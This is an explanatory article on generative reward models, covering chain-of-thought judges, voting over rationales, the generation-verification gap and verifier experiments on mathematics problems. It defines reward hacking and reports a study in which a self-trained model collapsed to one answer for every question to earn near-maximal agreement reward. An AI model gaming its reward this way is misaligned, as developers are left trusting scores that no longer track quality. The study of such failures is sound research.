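# How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning and Test-Time Self-Improvement Made Generative Reward Models Practical

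## What a reward model is, and how one can judge by writing

A reward model scores or ranks another model's answers. Developers of large language models use the scores to pick the best of several answers, or to train a model to give better ones. Most reward models have been language models converted to output only a number. A generative reward model keeps the ability to write, and gives its judgement in ordinary text tokens, which are words and word fragments. It can therefore write out its reasons before it reaches a verdict, and it can use extra computation to write several judgements of the same answer and combine them. Its advocates credit these two abilities for much of its success.

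### Why language models need reward models

A short program can score some tasks, for example by checking a final answer in mathematics against a reference or by running tests on code. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) calls such rewards rule-based and contrasts them with model-based rewards, which come from a learned function. Learned rewards are needed where nobody can write the rule. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by two different chatbots. A reader can look up who the president of the United States is, but not which poem is better. People can still compare the poems, and a reward model learns to predict such comparisons.

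The simplest use of the scores is best-of-N selection, which samples N answers to the same prompt, scores each, and keeps the one with the highest score. In one of Lambert's worked examples, a reward model scores four answers 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so best-of-N returns the first. This does not change the model that wrote the answers. As N grows, the pool is more likely to contain at least one good answer, but that answer still has to be identified. Xia, Qin and colleagues (2025) report in *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* that with imperfect scorers, the quality of the selected answer levels off and may even decline as the pool grows. A larger pool also contains more bad answers that happen to score well.

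In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable. This loop runs over thousands of batches. If the scores ultimately derive from human comparisons, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. An error in the reward model does more damage here than in best-of-N, because the policy gradually moves towards whatever the reward model scores too highly. Reward hacking occurs when the score rises without an improvement in the quality it is meant to measure.

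### The scalar reward model

The standard way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every item a positive strength $p$ and sets the probability that item A beats item B at $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$. If one writes each strength as $e^{r}$, where the score $r$ may be any number, the formula becomes

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

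Suppose a reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The predicted probability that a person prefers A is σ(2 − 1), or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same probability, because only the difference enters the formula. A difference of 3 would give about 95%. A score of 12 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

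Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over pairs of answers in which a person has chosen one and rejected the other. In the example, this loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. The size of the correction is proportional to one minus the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this factor as a built-in way of concentrating on hard examples. The factor is 0.73 for a pair that the model ranks wrongly by one point, 0.27 for a pair ranked correctly by one point, and 0.05 for a pair ranked correctly by three.

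To build a scalar reward model, developers take a pretrained language model and replace the part that predicts the next token with a small linear layer that turns the model's last internal state into one number. Scoring takes a single pass through the network, and the model writes nothing. The design needs little compute and remains in use. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), for example, uses a 72-billion-parameter model of this kind, trained on pairs of answers ranked by people.

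A verifier is a reward model that judges whether an answer is correct. A scalar verifier learns from single solutions labelled right or wrong, instead of from pairs, and outputs an estimated probability that the solution is correct. A process reward model scores each step of a solution separately, which requires labels for the steps.

The Bradley-Terry formula cannot represent cyclic preferences. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can reproduce the pattern, since $r_A$ would have to be larger than itself. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) makes this objection and proposes a more general preference model. A limitation that matters more for what follows is that a scalar reward model has only one pass through the network to find a mistake, however long or intricate the answer is. If it misses the mistake, running it again will not help.

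### Scoring rules for a judge that writes

A language model produces text one token at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then draws one. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) uses these probabilities to define scoring rules for a verifier that decides whether a solution $y$ to a problem $x$ is correct.

The most basic rule appends the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", written $I$ below, and takes the probability of the token "Yes" as the score:

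$$r_{\text{direct}}(x,y) = p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, I).$$

The verifier is trained with ordinary next-token prediction, with "Yes" as the target token after correct solutions and "No" after incorrect ones, and it needs no extra layer. Because the score is a probability, it can rank several solutions even if the model would answer "Yes" to all of them. This verifier works much like a scalar verifier, making one pass and producing one number. It answers in text but does not reason first, which makes it a useful point of comparison.

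The next rule lets the model reason first. A prompt to verify the solution step by step leads it to write a rationale $v$, the chain of thought that accompanies one judgement. Only then does the question follow, and the probability of "Yes" now depends on the rationale as well:

$$r_{\text{CoT}}(x,y) = p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, v, I), \qquad v \text{ sampled from the model}.$$

Since the model draws the tokens of the rationale at random, a second attempt may check different steps and end in a different score. Zhang and colleagues therefore sample K rationales and average:

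$$r_{K}(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, v_i, I).$$

The default is K = 32 rationales. The procedure is called majority voting, although it actually averages probabilities. If three rationales lead to probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10, the score is 0.65, whereas counting verdicts would give two votes to one. Averaging reduces the effect of a mistake in one rationale, but it cannot remove an error that the model makes every time.

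A yes-or-no question suits mathematics better than poems, so for open-ended answers a judge can write a score instead. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a model that writes a critique ending in a whole number from 1 to 10 for each answer, which a program then extracts. This kind of judging is called pointwise because each answer gets its own score, and the same format works for one answer or several. With only ten levels, ties are frequent. Liu and colleagues add up the scores from several samples, which also makes the scale finer, since the sum of eight judgements can fall anywhere from 8 to 80.

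In pairwise judging, a model decides which of two answers is better. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user asks for the names of two animal species that live in the ocean. One answer is "Dolphin and shark", and the other lists sharks, whales and dolphins. The trained judge writes that the first answer lacks detail, then notes that the user asked for two species and the second answer names three, and picks the first. The paper also describes a version without reasoning, which compares the probabilities of the two tokens that stand for the answers. Neither version assumes that all answers lie on one scale, so both allow circular preferences.

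Pairwise verdicts have practical drawbacks. They cannot rate a single answer, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of answers, from 6 pairs for 4 answers to 496 for 32. The order in which the answers are shown can also change the verdict. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave judges pairs of very similar answers and then swapped the order. GPT-4 reached the same verdict both times in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 24%. To address this, Zheng and colleagues asked twice, once in each order, and counted a win only if the two verdicts agreed. However, they warn that pointwise grades may miss small differences and may shift when the judge model changes.

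Some reward models are hybrids. The model in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) writes criteria and an evaluation of each answer, and a linear layer then computes the reward from the network's internal state. Liu and colleagues call such designs semi-scalar.

### Which judgements change when sampled again

Voting can help only if repeated judgements differ. A scalar reward model returns the same score for the same answer every time, and reading the probability of "Yes" directly also gives a fixed score. Sampling "Yes" or "No" a hundred times would only approximate that probability, which is already available from the first pass. When the model writes a rationale before its verdict, the reasoning can differ between samples, so voting can help. The table lists the consequences.

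| Form of judgement | Changes when sampled again? | Usual way to combine samples |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar score | No | None |
| Probability of "Yes", no rationale | No | None |
| Rationale, then probability of "Yes" | Yes | Average |
| Critique, then scalar layer | Yes, though often only slightly | Average |
| Critique, then written score | Yes | Sum |
| Pairwise token probabilities, no rationale | No | None |
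| Rationale, then pairwise verdict | Yes | Majority |

How much the judgements vary depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of tokens. Lambert notes that practitioners often set it to zero to make a judge's ratings steadier. That rules out useful voting, because the judgements then barely differ. Liu and colleagues, who did use voting, set the temperature to 0.5. Judgements usually vary because the reasoning varies, but a judge that writes no rationale can still use extra computation if the input changes, for instance if the answers are reordered or the instruction is reworded.

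### Chain of thought, test-time self-improvement and bootstrapping

A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes before its final output. Each new token depends on all the text before it, so the judge's reasoning becomes part of the input for its verdict. The answer being judged often contains a chain of thought too, but from here on the term refers to the judge's own unless stated otherwise.

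Test-time compute is computation used when a model is run rather than when it is trained. In test-time self-improvement, a model uses some of this compute to improve its own output. Three methods matter for judges.

Xia and colleagues point out that majority voting over samples, described earlier, requires an easy way to tell whether two outputs agree, which limits its use for open-ended writing. Agreement between judges' verdicts is easy to check, because two verdicts of "A" are identical.

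A model can also write a longer chain of thought. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 use the extra length to check earlier steps, go back after an error and try other approaches. Developers train this behaviour using long reasoning texts from a stronger model, or reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A longer rationale takes more time because the model generates its tokens one after another, whereas it can generate separate samples in parallel.

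To criticise and revise, a model drafts an output, writes feedback on the draft, and uses that feedback to write a new version. According to Xia and colleagues, this improves results when the feedback comes from a reliable outside source, such as a program that runs the code. When a model has only its own opinion to go on, most studies of reasoning and planning tasks find little or no gain, and further rounds can make the output worse. A judge that criticises someone else's answer is reasoning about that answer, and it counts as revising in this sense only if it reviews its own judgement and changes it.

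Unlike these methods, bootstrapping changes the model, by training it on those of its own outputs that pass a check. Mahan and colleagues take their procedure from an earlier method, the Self-Taught Reasoner. The model writes a rationale and an answer for each of a set of questions whose correct answers are known. It is then trained on the rationales that led to correct answers, and the cycle repeats. In a variant, the model is shown the correct answer to each question it got wrong and asked for a rationale that leads to it. When the model is a judge, each question is a pair of responses, and the correct answer is the response that a person preferred.

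The check is weaker for judges than for people solving equations, because a random choice between two verdicts is right half the time, so a worthless rationale can pass. Zhang and colleagues found that rationales filtered this way were often poor, and improved them by showing a reference solution to the model that wrote them. Bootstrapping and test-time methods are often combined. Voting over 32 rationales requires generating all 32 for every verdict, whereas a bootstrapped judge may give a better verdict from a single rationale.

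### Origins

Most of these elements already appeared in *Constitutional AI* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic on training a harmless assistant with a written list of principles. In the first stage of training, a model criticised and revised its own answers. Asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it first recommended an app, then criticised this answer as an invasion of privacy and wrote a refusal. The researchers then trained a model on the revisions, an early use of test-time self-improvement in training. When they left out the critique, smaller models did worse, but large models showed no noticeable difference.

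In the second stage a language model replaced human raters. It read a conversation, one principle and two possible replies, and the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to the tokens for (A) and (B). They drew the principle at random from a set of 16 and found that this variety made the scores more robust. Reasoning step by step before choosing made larger models considerably more accurate on test comparisons, and averaging over five samples improved accuracy slightly more. But the reasoning usually stated which reply was better, which pushed the probability of the verdict close to 0 or 1 and made it a poor guide to how sure the model should be. The researchers therefore clamped the probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent. They then trained a conventional preference model on the verdicts, and that model supplied the rewards for the policy.

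Zheng and colleagues made the prompted judge a common tool the following year. They compared chatbots using general chat models as judges, with instructions but no special training. GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. It did badly on mathematics, accepting a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials on ten problems, sometimes when it could solve the problem if asked separately. Prompting it to reason step by step reduced the failures to 6, and giving it a reference solution reduced them to 3. The standard comparison prompt already asked for a short explanation before the verdict, which suggests that the content of the reasoning matters and that having some text before the verdict is not enough.

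Specially trained judges also appeared in 2023, among them PandaLM, JudgeLM, Prometheus and Auto-J, which *FairJudge* (2026) lists as work on automated evaluation. In 2024, researchers began training judges as reward models and testing them against scalar ones. Zhang and colleagues trained verifiers this way and reported large gains in best-of-N selection. Mahan and colleagues trained judges for pairwise preferences and found that they matched scalar models on familiar data and outperformed them on unfamiliar data. However, Lambert still writes in the November 2026 edition of his textbook that generative reward models tend to trail the established kind on reward-model benchmarks.

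### What a comparison has to separate

Unlike a scalar reward model, a judge that votes over 32 rationales answers in text tokens, reasons, and uses many times the computation, so separate comparisons are needed to isolate the effect of each difference. Comparing a direct "Yes" score with a scalar score isolates the effect of the format, provided that both models start from the same base model and learn from the same data. Comparing one rationale with none shows the effect of reasoning, though part of that effect could be due to computation alone, because one rationale may run to hundreds of tokens while the direct score needs only one. Comparing 32 rationales with one shows what more sampling adds.

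The training data can also obscure how much the reasoning itself helps. Zhang and colleagues trained their mathematics verifiers on rationales written by a different model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, which convey more than right-or-wrong labels do. The choice of base model raises a similar problem. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which presents a collection of human preference data, reports that training a generative reward model failed with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct but succeeded with a related model that reasons before it responds. The paper concludes that the approach requires a model that thinks first, which is plausible, but the two models also differ in size and earlier training.

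When a generative reward model does better, experiments therefore need to measure how much of the gain comes from the text format, how much from the reasoning, and how much from the extra compute.

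## Theoretical reasons for reasoning before scoring

There are three main arguments that a judge will do better if it reasons before it scores. Written steps give a model more serial computation than a single pass allows. Averaging over several rationales reduces random error. And judging an answer can be easier than producing one, so a model may be able to recognise better answers than it usually writes. Each argument depends on assumptions that may not hold for a real judge.

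### Written steps add serial computation

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, has a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all the input tokens in parallel, so a longer input makes the computation wider but no deeper. A model with 32 layers goes through 32 rounds of computation before it outputs a token, whether it is checking one line of algebra or two hundred. If that token is the score, the judge has only those 32 rounds to reach it. If the judge writes out a reasoning step first, that step becomes part of the input, and the next token gets another 32 rounds that can build on it.

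Complexity theory makes this precise by comparing networks with circuits of logic gates. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with a number of gates at most polynomial in the input length. Transformers that answer immediately can solve only problems in this class. NC¹ allows the depth to grow logarithmically with the input length. Most complexity theorists believe that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰, but this is unproven, so the theorems below assume it.

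*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves that if a transformer's number of layers is fixed and its width grows at any polynomial rate, then at some expression length it cannot directly give the right value of every arithmetic expression with brackets. The arithmetic uses whole numbers modulo a prime. The same limit holds for systems of linear equations. But if the model may write out its working, five layers of constant width are enough for arithmetic and four for equations. The model does one operation at a time, reducing 2 × (3 + 4 × 5) to 2 × (3 + 20), then 2 × 23, then 46. Each line goes back in as input, so the effective depth of the computation grows with the length of the working.

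How much a chain of thought adds depends on its length. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved the following limits on what a transformer can compute when it writes $t(n)$ tokens before answering an input of length $n$.

| Tokens written before the answer | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Only problems solvable with logarithmic memory |
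| Proportional to n | Everything a finite-state machine can recognise, and some more |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help. This suggests that a judge gains little serial computation from writing a two-sentence rationale about a ten-page proof, but could gain a lot from writing one that works through the proof.

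### What the theorems leave open about judges

Feng and colleagues, like Merrill and Sabharwal, analysed models that solve problems, but a judge also sees a proposed answer, which can make its task much easier. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) discusses this for process reward models. If a solution spells out every operation, each line follows from a few earlier ones, so a single pass can check all the lines in parallel, however long the solution is. If the solution skips work that needs many serial steps, a one-pass judge cannot check the line that follows without redoing that work. When the answer is only a final result, a one-pass judge can verify it only if a one-pass model could have solved the problem. The argument for reasoning before scoring is therefore strongest for answers that leave out much of their working.

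He and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to every transformer, regardless of training. If the chain of thought is replaced with something unrelated to its content, such as filler tokens, accuracy can be no higher than the best a fixed-depth circuit can reach. A fixed number of passes is also such a circuit, so the limit still applies when combining many scores produced without a rationale.

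To test this, they trained small transformers to follow a sequence of moves among 60 possible states and name the final one. With a chain of thought, the models were always right on sequences of up to 128 moves. When the researchers replaced the chain, accuracy fell to 1.5–1.9%, about the same as guessing (1.7%). Models trained without a chain could follow about 8 moves with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. A single pass does have a limit, but a deep network may reach it only on long inputs. General-purpose models did far worse than their depth would allow. On a version of the task in words, Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters scored at most 3% without a chain, even for four moves.

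Another bound needs no unproved assumption, but Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, calculated that for a 7-billion-parameter model it applies only to prompts longer than about $10^{10^{34}}$ tokens. Kurtulush also tested three models on ordinary benchmarks. Chain of thought raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points on two mathematics benchmarks, and by 0 to 4.6 points on two multiple-choice benchmarks that mostly test knowledge. On programming tasks, the largest model gained 23 points and the smallest lost 29. These results broadly fit the idea that reasoning helps when a task needs many dependent steps, but the models were answering questions rather than judging answers.

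The theorems are even less informative about whether a particular judge reasons well. The positive results prove that suitable weights exist, but Merrill and Sabharwal caution that this does not mean training will find them. The impossibility results apply to trained models, but they only guarantee failure on some inputs, which may be rare or very long. Neither kind of result guarantees that a rationale is correct or that the verdict follows from it. Both kinds also cover only problems with a defined input length and solution, which excludes judging whether one poem is better than another.

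### Averaging reduces random error

Suppose a judge's score differs from the true quality of an answer by a constant error $b$, which the judge makes every time, plus a random error with variance $\sigma^2$ that changes with each rationale. If the random errors are independent, the average of $K$ scores has an expected squared error of

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{K}.$$

With K = 32, the default in *Generative Verifiers*, the typical size of the random error shrinks by a factor of √32, or about 5.7.

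For verdicts with two options, the corresponding result is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If each of $K$ votes is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and $K$ is odd, the majority is right with probability

$$P_K = \sum_{j=(K+1)/2}^{K} \binom{K}{j}\, p^{\,j}(1-p)^{K-j}.$$

Majority voting makes a judge's more frequent verdict more likely to win, whether or not that verdict is correct. If a judge is right 70% of the time and votes three times, all three votes are right in 34.3% of cases and exactly two in 44.1%, so the majority is right in 78.4%. With five votes, the majority is right in 83.7%. On a hard item where the same judge is right only 40% of the time, three votes lower its accuracy to 35.2% and five lower it to 31.7%.

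### Shared errors weaken the gain

The simple jury theorem assumes that voters are independent and competent. Spiekermann's *Jury theorems* calls this version problematic. Repeated votes by one judge on one item can be independent, since only the random choice of tokens differs between them. But the judge's chance of being right varies from item to item, so across a whole test, its votes on the same item tend to be right or wrong together. The table compares three imaginary judges, each right on 70% of single votes.

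| Judge | 1 vote | 3 votes | 5 votes | 11 votes | Unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% right on every item | 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 92.2% | 100% |
| 80% right on three quarters of items, 40% on the rest | 70% | 76.0% | 78.6% | 80.3% | 75% |
| Always right on 70% of items, always wrong on the rest | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The judge in the middle row improves at first because its accuracy on the easier items quickly approaches 100%. It then gets worse as its accuracy on the hard quarter falls towards zero. Single-vote accuracy does not distinguish these judges, so *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) derives bounds on the benefit of voting from how the success probability varies across items. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) gives examples that all start at 75% and then stay level, fall quickly, or dip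 and later recover.

Real judges have such hard items too. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B judged coding agents' work nine times against each criterion in a list. For 19.8% of the criteria, most of the nine verdicts were wrong, so voting settled on the wrong verdict. Accuracy on this group fell from 10.5% with one vote to zero with nine, but the zero is true by construction because the same nine runs determined which criteria were in the group.

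More votes make a judge more consistent. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a single verdict matched the majority of 50 verdicts by the same judge 86.6% of the time, and adding a few more votes quickly raised that rate. The rate shows how many votes a judge needs to reach a stable verdict, but it doesn't measure whether that verdict is correct.

The loss from shared errors has a simple formula for three voters. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, a paper about share recommendations by language models, assumes that the voters' common chance of being right varies between items according to a beta distribution. If their average accuracy is $p$ and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the majority is right with probability

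$$p + p(1-p)(2p-1)\,\frac{(1-\rho)^2}{1+\rho}.$$

For p = 0.7 this gives 78.4% when the errors are unrelated, 71.4% when the correlation is 0.5, and 70% when the voters always err together. A moderate correlation therefore removes most of the benefit.

One might hope to avoid the problem by using different models as judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority of 100 human annotators served as the correct label. The number of independent votes that $k$ correlated votes are worth is roughly

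$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi},$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones, and with this correlation even an unlimited panel would be worth only about 2.6. The majority was right on 72.0% of items, where independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%, and the best single judge reached 71.8%. The loss of independence persisted when the judges reasoned step by step. Weighting the votes more cleverly recovered at most 11% of the shortfall.

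Voting over short rationales also cannot always replace a longer one. *Let Me Think!* (2025) argues that one long chain of thought can be worth exponentially many short ones, and gives the example of deciding whether two points in a network are connected. If every short rationale stops before the decisive step, combining their votes does not help.

### The generation-verification gap

Some problems are hard to solve but easy to check, like a large sudoku. If language models judge answers better than they write them, a model can improve its results by sampling several answers and keeping those it rates highly. The generation-verification gap measures this improvement.

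Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define it for a model $f$ that writes answers and a model $g$ that judges them. Let $J(f)$ be the average quality of $f$'s answers, and let $\hat u_g(x,y)$ be the score that $g$ gives to answer $y$ to prompt $x$. A weight function $w$ turns scores into weights, for instance 1 above a threshold and 0 below it. This changes the probability of each answer to

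$$f_g(y\mid x) \propto f(y\mid x)\, w\big(\hat u_g(x,y)\big),$$

and the gap is the resulting change in average quality:

$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f_g) - J(f).$$

When a model judges its own answers, $g = f$. Suppose it answers a question correctly 40% of the time, and as a judge it accepts 80% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Out of every 100 answers, it accepts 32 correct and 18 wrong ones, so 64% of the accepted answers are correct and the gap is 64 − 40 = 24 percentage points. A judge that accepted correct and wrong answers at the same rate would have a gap of zero. Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each prompt by the room left for improvement. In this example, the relative gap is 24/60, or 40%.

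They measured the gap in models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH. The models had been pretrained on large amounts of text but not trained further as assistants. Each model wrote 128 answers per problem and judged each answer once. The multiple-choice method used the probability of the token "Correct" as the score, with no rationale. In the chain-of-thought methods, the model wrote a justification followed by a grade from 1 to 10 or a yes-or-no verdict. Another method compared answers with each other in a knockout tournament.

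Under nearly all methods, the smallest models, including Qwen-1.5 and Qwen-2 with half a billion parameters and Llama-2 with 7 billion, had no positive gap, although they solved some of the problems. Multiple-choice judging also gave no positive gap for some medium-sized models, whereas chain-of-thought judging gave one for every medium and large model. With some methods, notably chain of thought with a grade, the relative gap rose steadily with pretraining compute, while the absolute gap showed no such trend. Song and colleagues suggest that the relative gap grows in proportion to the logarithm of pretraining compute.

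Chain of thought was more stable, but its gap was not always larger. In a comparison of Qwen-2 models at each method's best threshold, the 1.5-billion-parameter model had a gap of 5.3 points using multiple choice and 2.8 using chain of thought with a grade. Even the half-billion model reached 3.4 points with multiple choice. At 72 billion parameters, the two methods were close, at 2.4 and 2.1 points. Each judge wrote only one rationale per answer, so these figures exclude any gain from voting.

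Song and colleagues also paired different writers with different judges. For a given writer, the gap grew as the judge became more capable. It shrank for a given judge as the writer became more capable, presumably because the remaining errors were harder to spot.

Their sudoku test shows why a check that takes little computation may still be too hard for a weak model. On 4-by-4 puzzles, Qwen-2 models with up to 7 billion parameters had gaps close to zero. The 72-billion-parameter model solved 8.8% of the puzzles and gained 17 points by selecting among its own answers. To check a solution, a model has to go through the rows, columns and blocks without losing track.

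These results suggest why generative reward models were not practical until base models became capable enough. A judge that cannot tell good answers from bad ones writes rationales that add noise. Voting then reinforces many wrong verdicts, and bootstrapping yields few sound rationales to train on. Researchers could describe the method in 2022, but many of the models available then were too weak for it. The evidence is indirect, because Song and colleagues prompted their judges with a few examples and did not train them to judge. Training might give a small model an ability that prompting does not bring out.

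### Sharpening

It may seem odd that a model can improve through its own judgements, since it receives no new information. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain this as sharpening. A model may contain knowledge that its usual answers do not show, and self-improvement shifts its output towards the answers it rates highest. If $r_{\text{self}}$ is the model's score for its own answer, the aim is to return

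$$\hat y(x) \approx \arg\max_y\, r_{\text{self}}(y\mid x).$$

The simplest such score is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole answer. Calculating it for one answer is easy, but finding the answer with the highest probability can be extremely hard, so a search can help. Huang and colleagues sampled 50 answers per question with seven models on six tasks and kept the most probable. This often gave better results than the usual method of choosing the most probable token at each step.

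Sharpening through sampling requires coverage, which means the model must already give good answers a reasonable probability. A good answer with a probability of 1% has a 39% chance of appearing among 50 samples, but one with a probability of one in a million will almost never appear. Huang and colleagues show that reinforcement learning can sometimes get around this requirement through deliberate exploration.

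Voting over rationales can be seen as sharpening a judge's verdict. It selects the verdict the judge reaches most often, which helps if single rationales often contain errors, but it cannot add knowledge the judge lacks. Bootstrapping on human preferences goes beyond sharpening because the human labels add information.

Sharpening also fails if the model's own score stops tracking quality. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) rewarded a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. At first it improved almost as fast as a model trained with the correct answers. On the hardest training set, its accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The model ended up giving nearly the same final answer to every question, so its answers agreed almost perfectly and it earned almost the maximum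 reward.

### Factual questions

Checking helps less with factual questions than with puzzles, because it cannot produce a fact that the model never learned. Song and colleagues found almost no generation-verification gap on 3,610 trivia questions. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% of them correctly, and selecting among its own answers improved this by less than one percentage point. They suggest that recalling an answer and recognising it depend on the same stored knowledge.

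In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight models from four families on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and tested them throughout training. The models learned to recognise a correct answer before they could produce it. More training usually closed this gap, but further training on unrelated facts reopened it, because the models' ability to produce the answers declined faster than their ability to recognise them.

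The two findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Davidson and colleagues showed the models correct and incorrect answers, whereas Song and colleagues let each model choose among its own answers. In the second setup, a model that recognises a fact but cannot produce it will have no correct answer to choose, though it could still be useful for judging another model's answers. It is unclear how much reasoning contributes here, since Davidson and colleagues told their models to reason in every test.

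They also found that models retrained with a new answer to an old question gave the new answer but accepted both as correct. The training text had never stated that the old answer was now wrong. Such a judge would accept an outdated answer, and more votes would probably not help, because its rationales would all draw on the same outdated knowledge.

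## Experiments on answers that can be checked

In mathematics, code and logic, researchers can hide the answer key from a judge and count how often its verdicts agree with the key. They have used this setup to compare reasoning and non-reasoning judges.

### The first comparison

In the founding experiment, Zhang and colleagues took about 7,200 training problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and had Gemini 1.0 Pro write 50 solutions to each. From these they drew up to 16 correct and 16 incorrect solutions per problem. Gemini then wrote rationales that checked these solutions, using a correct solution to the same problem as a reference. The researchers kept a rationale only if its verdict matched the answer key. They also dropped any solution for which half or more of the rationales disagreed with the key, since a solution can reach the right number through faulty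 steps.

They trained Gemma models with 2, 7 and 9 billion parameters on these rationales. The Gemma verifiers never saw the reference solutions, either in training or in use. The training loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{verify}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{solve}}.$$

Both parts of the objective use the ordinary next-token loss. The first trains the model on rationales and verdicts, and the second trains it on correct solutions, so the model practises solving problems as well as checking them. For GSM8K, the weight $\lambda$ was 1/4. Some practice at solving problems improved the verdicts, but too much made them worse.

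The main baseline was a scalar verifier built from the same Gemma models. Another was a verifier trained by direct preference optimisation to assign correct solutions a higher probability than incorrect ones. It used a solution's probability as its score. The researchers also prompted Gemini 1.0 Pro, without special training, to judge solutions using 32 votes, and took a majority vote among the solutions with no verifier.

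Gemini solved 73% of the GSM8K test problems with one solution per problem, and 93.4% when the 9-billion-parameter reasoning verifier picked the best of 16. On MATH, a set of much harder competition problems, picking from 32 solutions raised accuracy from 28% to 44.6%, although the verifier had trained only on grade-school problems. The reasoning verifier needed only about 5 solutions per problem to match the scalar verifier's accuracy with 32.

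The rises from 73% to 93.4% and from 28% to 44.6% are measured against a baseline with no selection, so reasoning accounts for only part of them. Results on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models, allow a direct comparison with the scalar verifier.

| Subject | One solution | Scalar verifier | Reasoning verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
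| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

In abstract algebra, the scalar verifier gains 12.1 points over a single solution, and the reasoning verifier adds another 3.5. The reasoning verifier's lead is larger in harder subjects.

Zhang and colleagues also tested verifiers on two word puzzles, sorting words alphabetically and joining the last letters of words. This was an ideal case because a program wrote the training rationales without mistakes. The verifiers trained on lists of two to four words and then judged solutions for lists of five or six. Using them to select solutions raised the share of solved puzzles from 5% to 45.3%, close to what a perfect verifier would have achieved with the same solutions.

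### A wrong answer that looks right

In one GSM8K problem, Tim replaces a $60 cable package with Netflix, Hulu and Disney Plus. Each service normally costs $10 a month, but he saves 20% on Hulu and Disney Plus by bundling them. The question is how much he saves by cancelling cable.

The candidate solution takes 80% of $10 to get a bundle price of $8, adds $10 for Netflix, and subtracts the $18 total from $60 to get $42. Its arithmetic is correct and it reads like a good solution, but it misses the word "each" in the problem. The two bundled services cost $20 before the discount and $16 after it, so Tim pays $26 and saves $34.

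The scalar verifier scored this solution 0.999. The reasoning verifier accepted the first two steps, marked the $8 bundle as incorrect, calculated $20 × 0.8 = $16, and carried the correction through to $34. Its score, averaged over its rationales, was 0.0015. With the default of 32 rationales, all of them must have rejected the solution, because even one that ended at a probability of 0.5 would have raised the average to at least 0.0156.

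The rationale labels its corrected figures "Expected Answer", a phrase from the prompt that gave Gemini the reference solution. Gemma had no reference solution, so it worked out the figures itself. It seems to have learned to solve the problem again alongside the candidate solution and compare the two line by line, which would be hard to do in a single pass.

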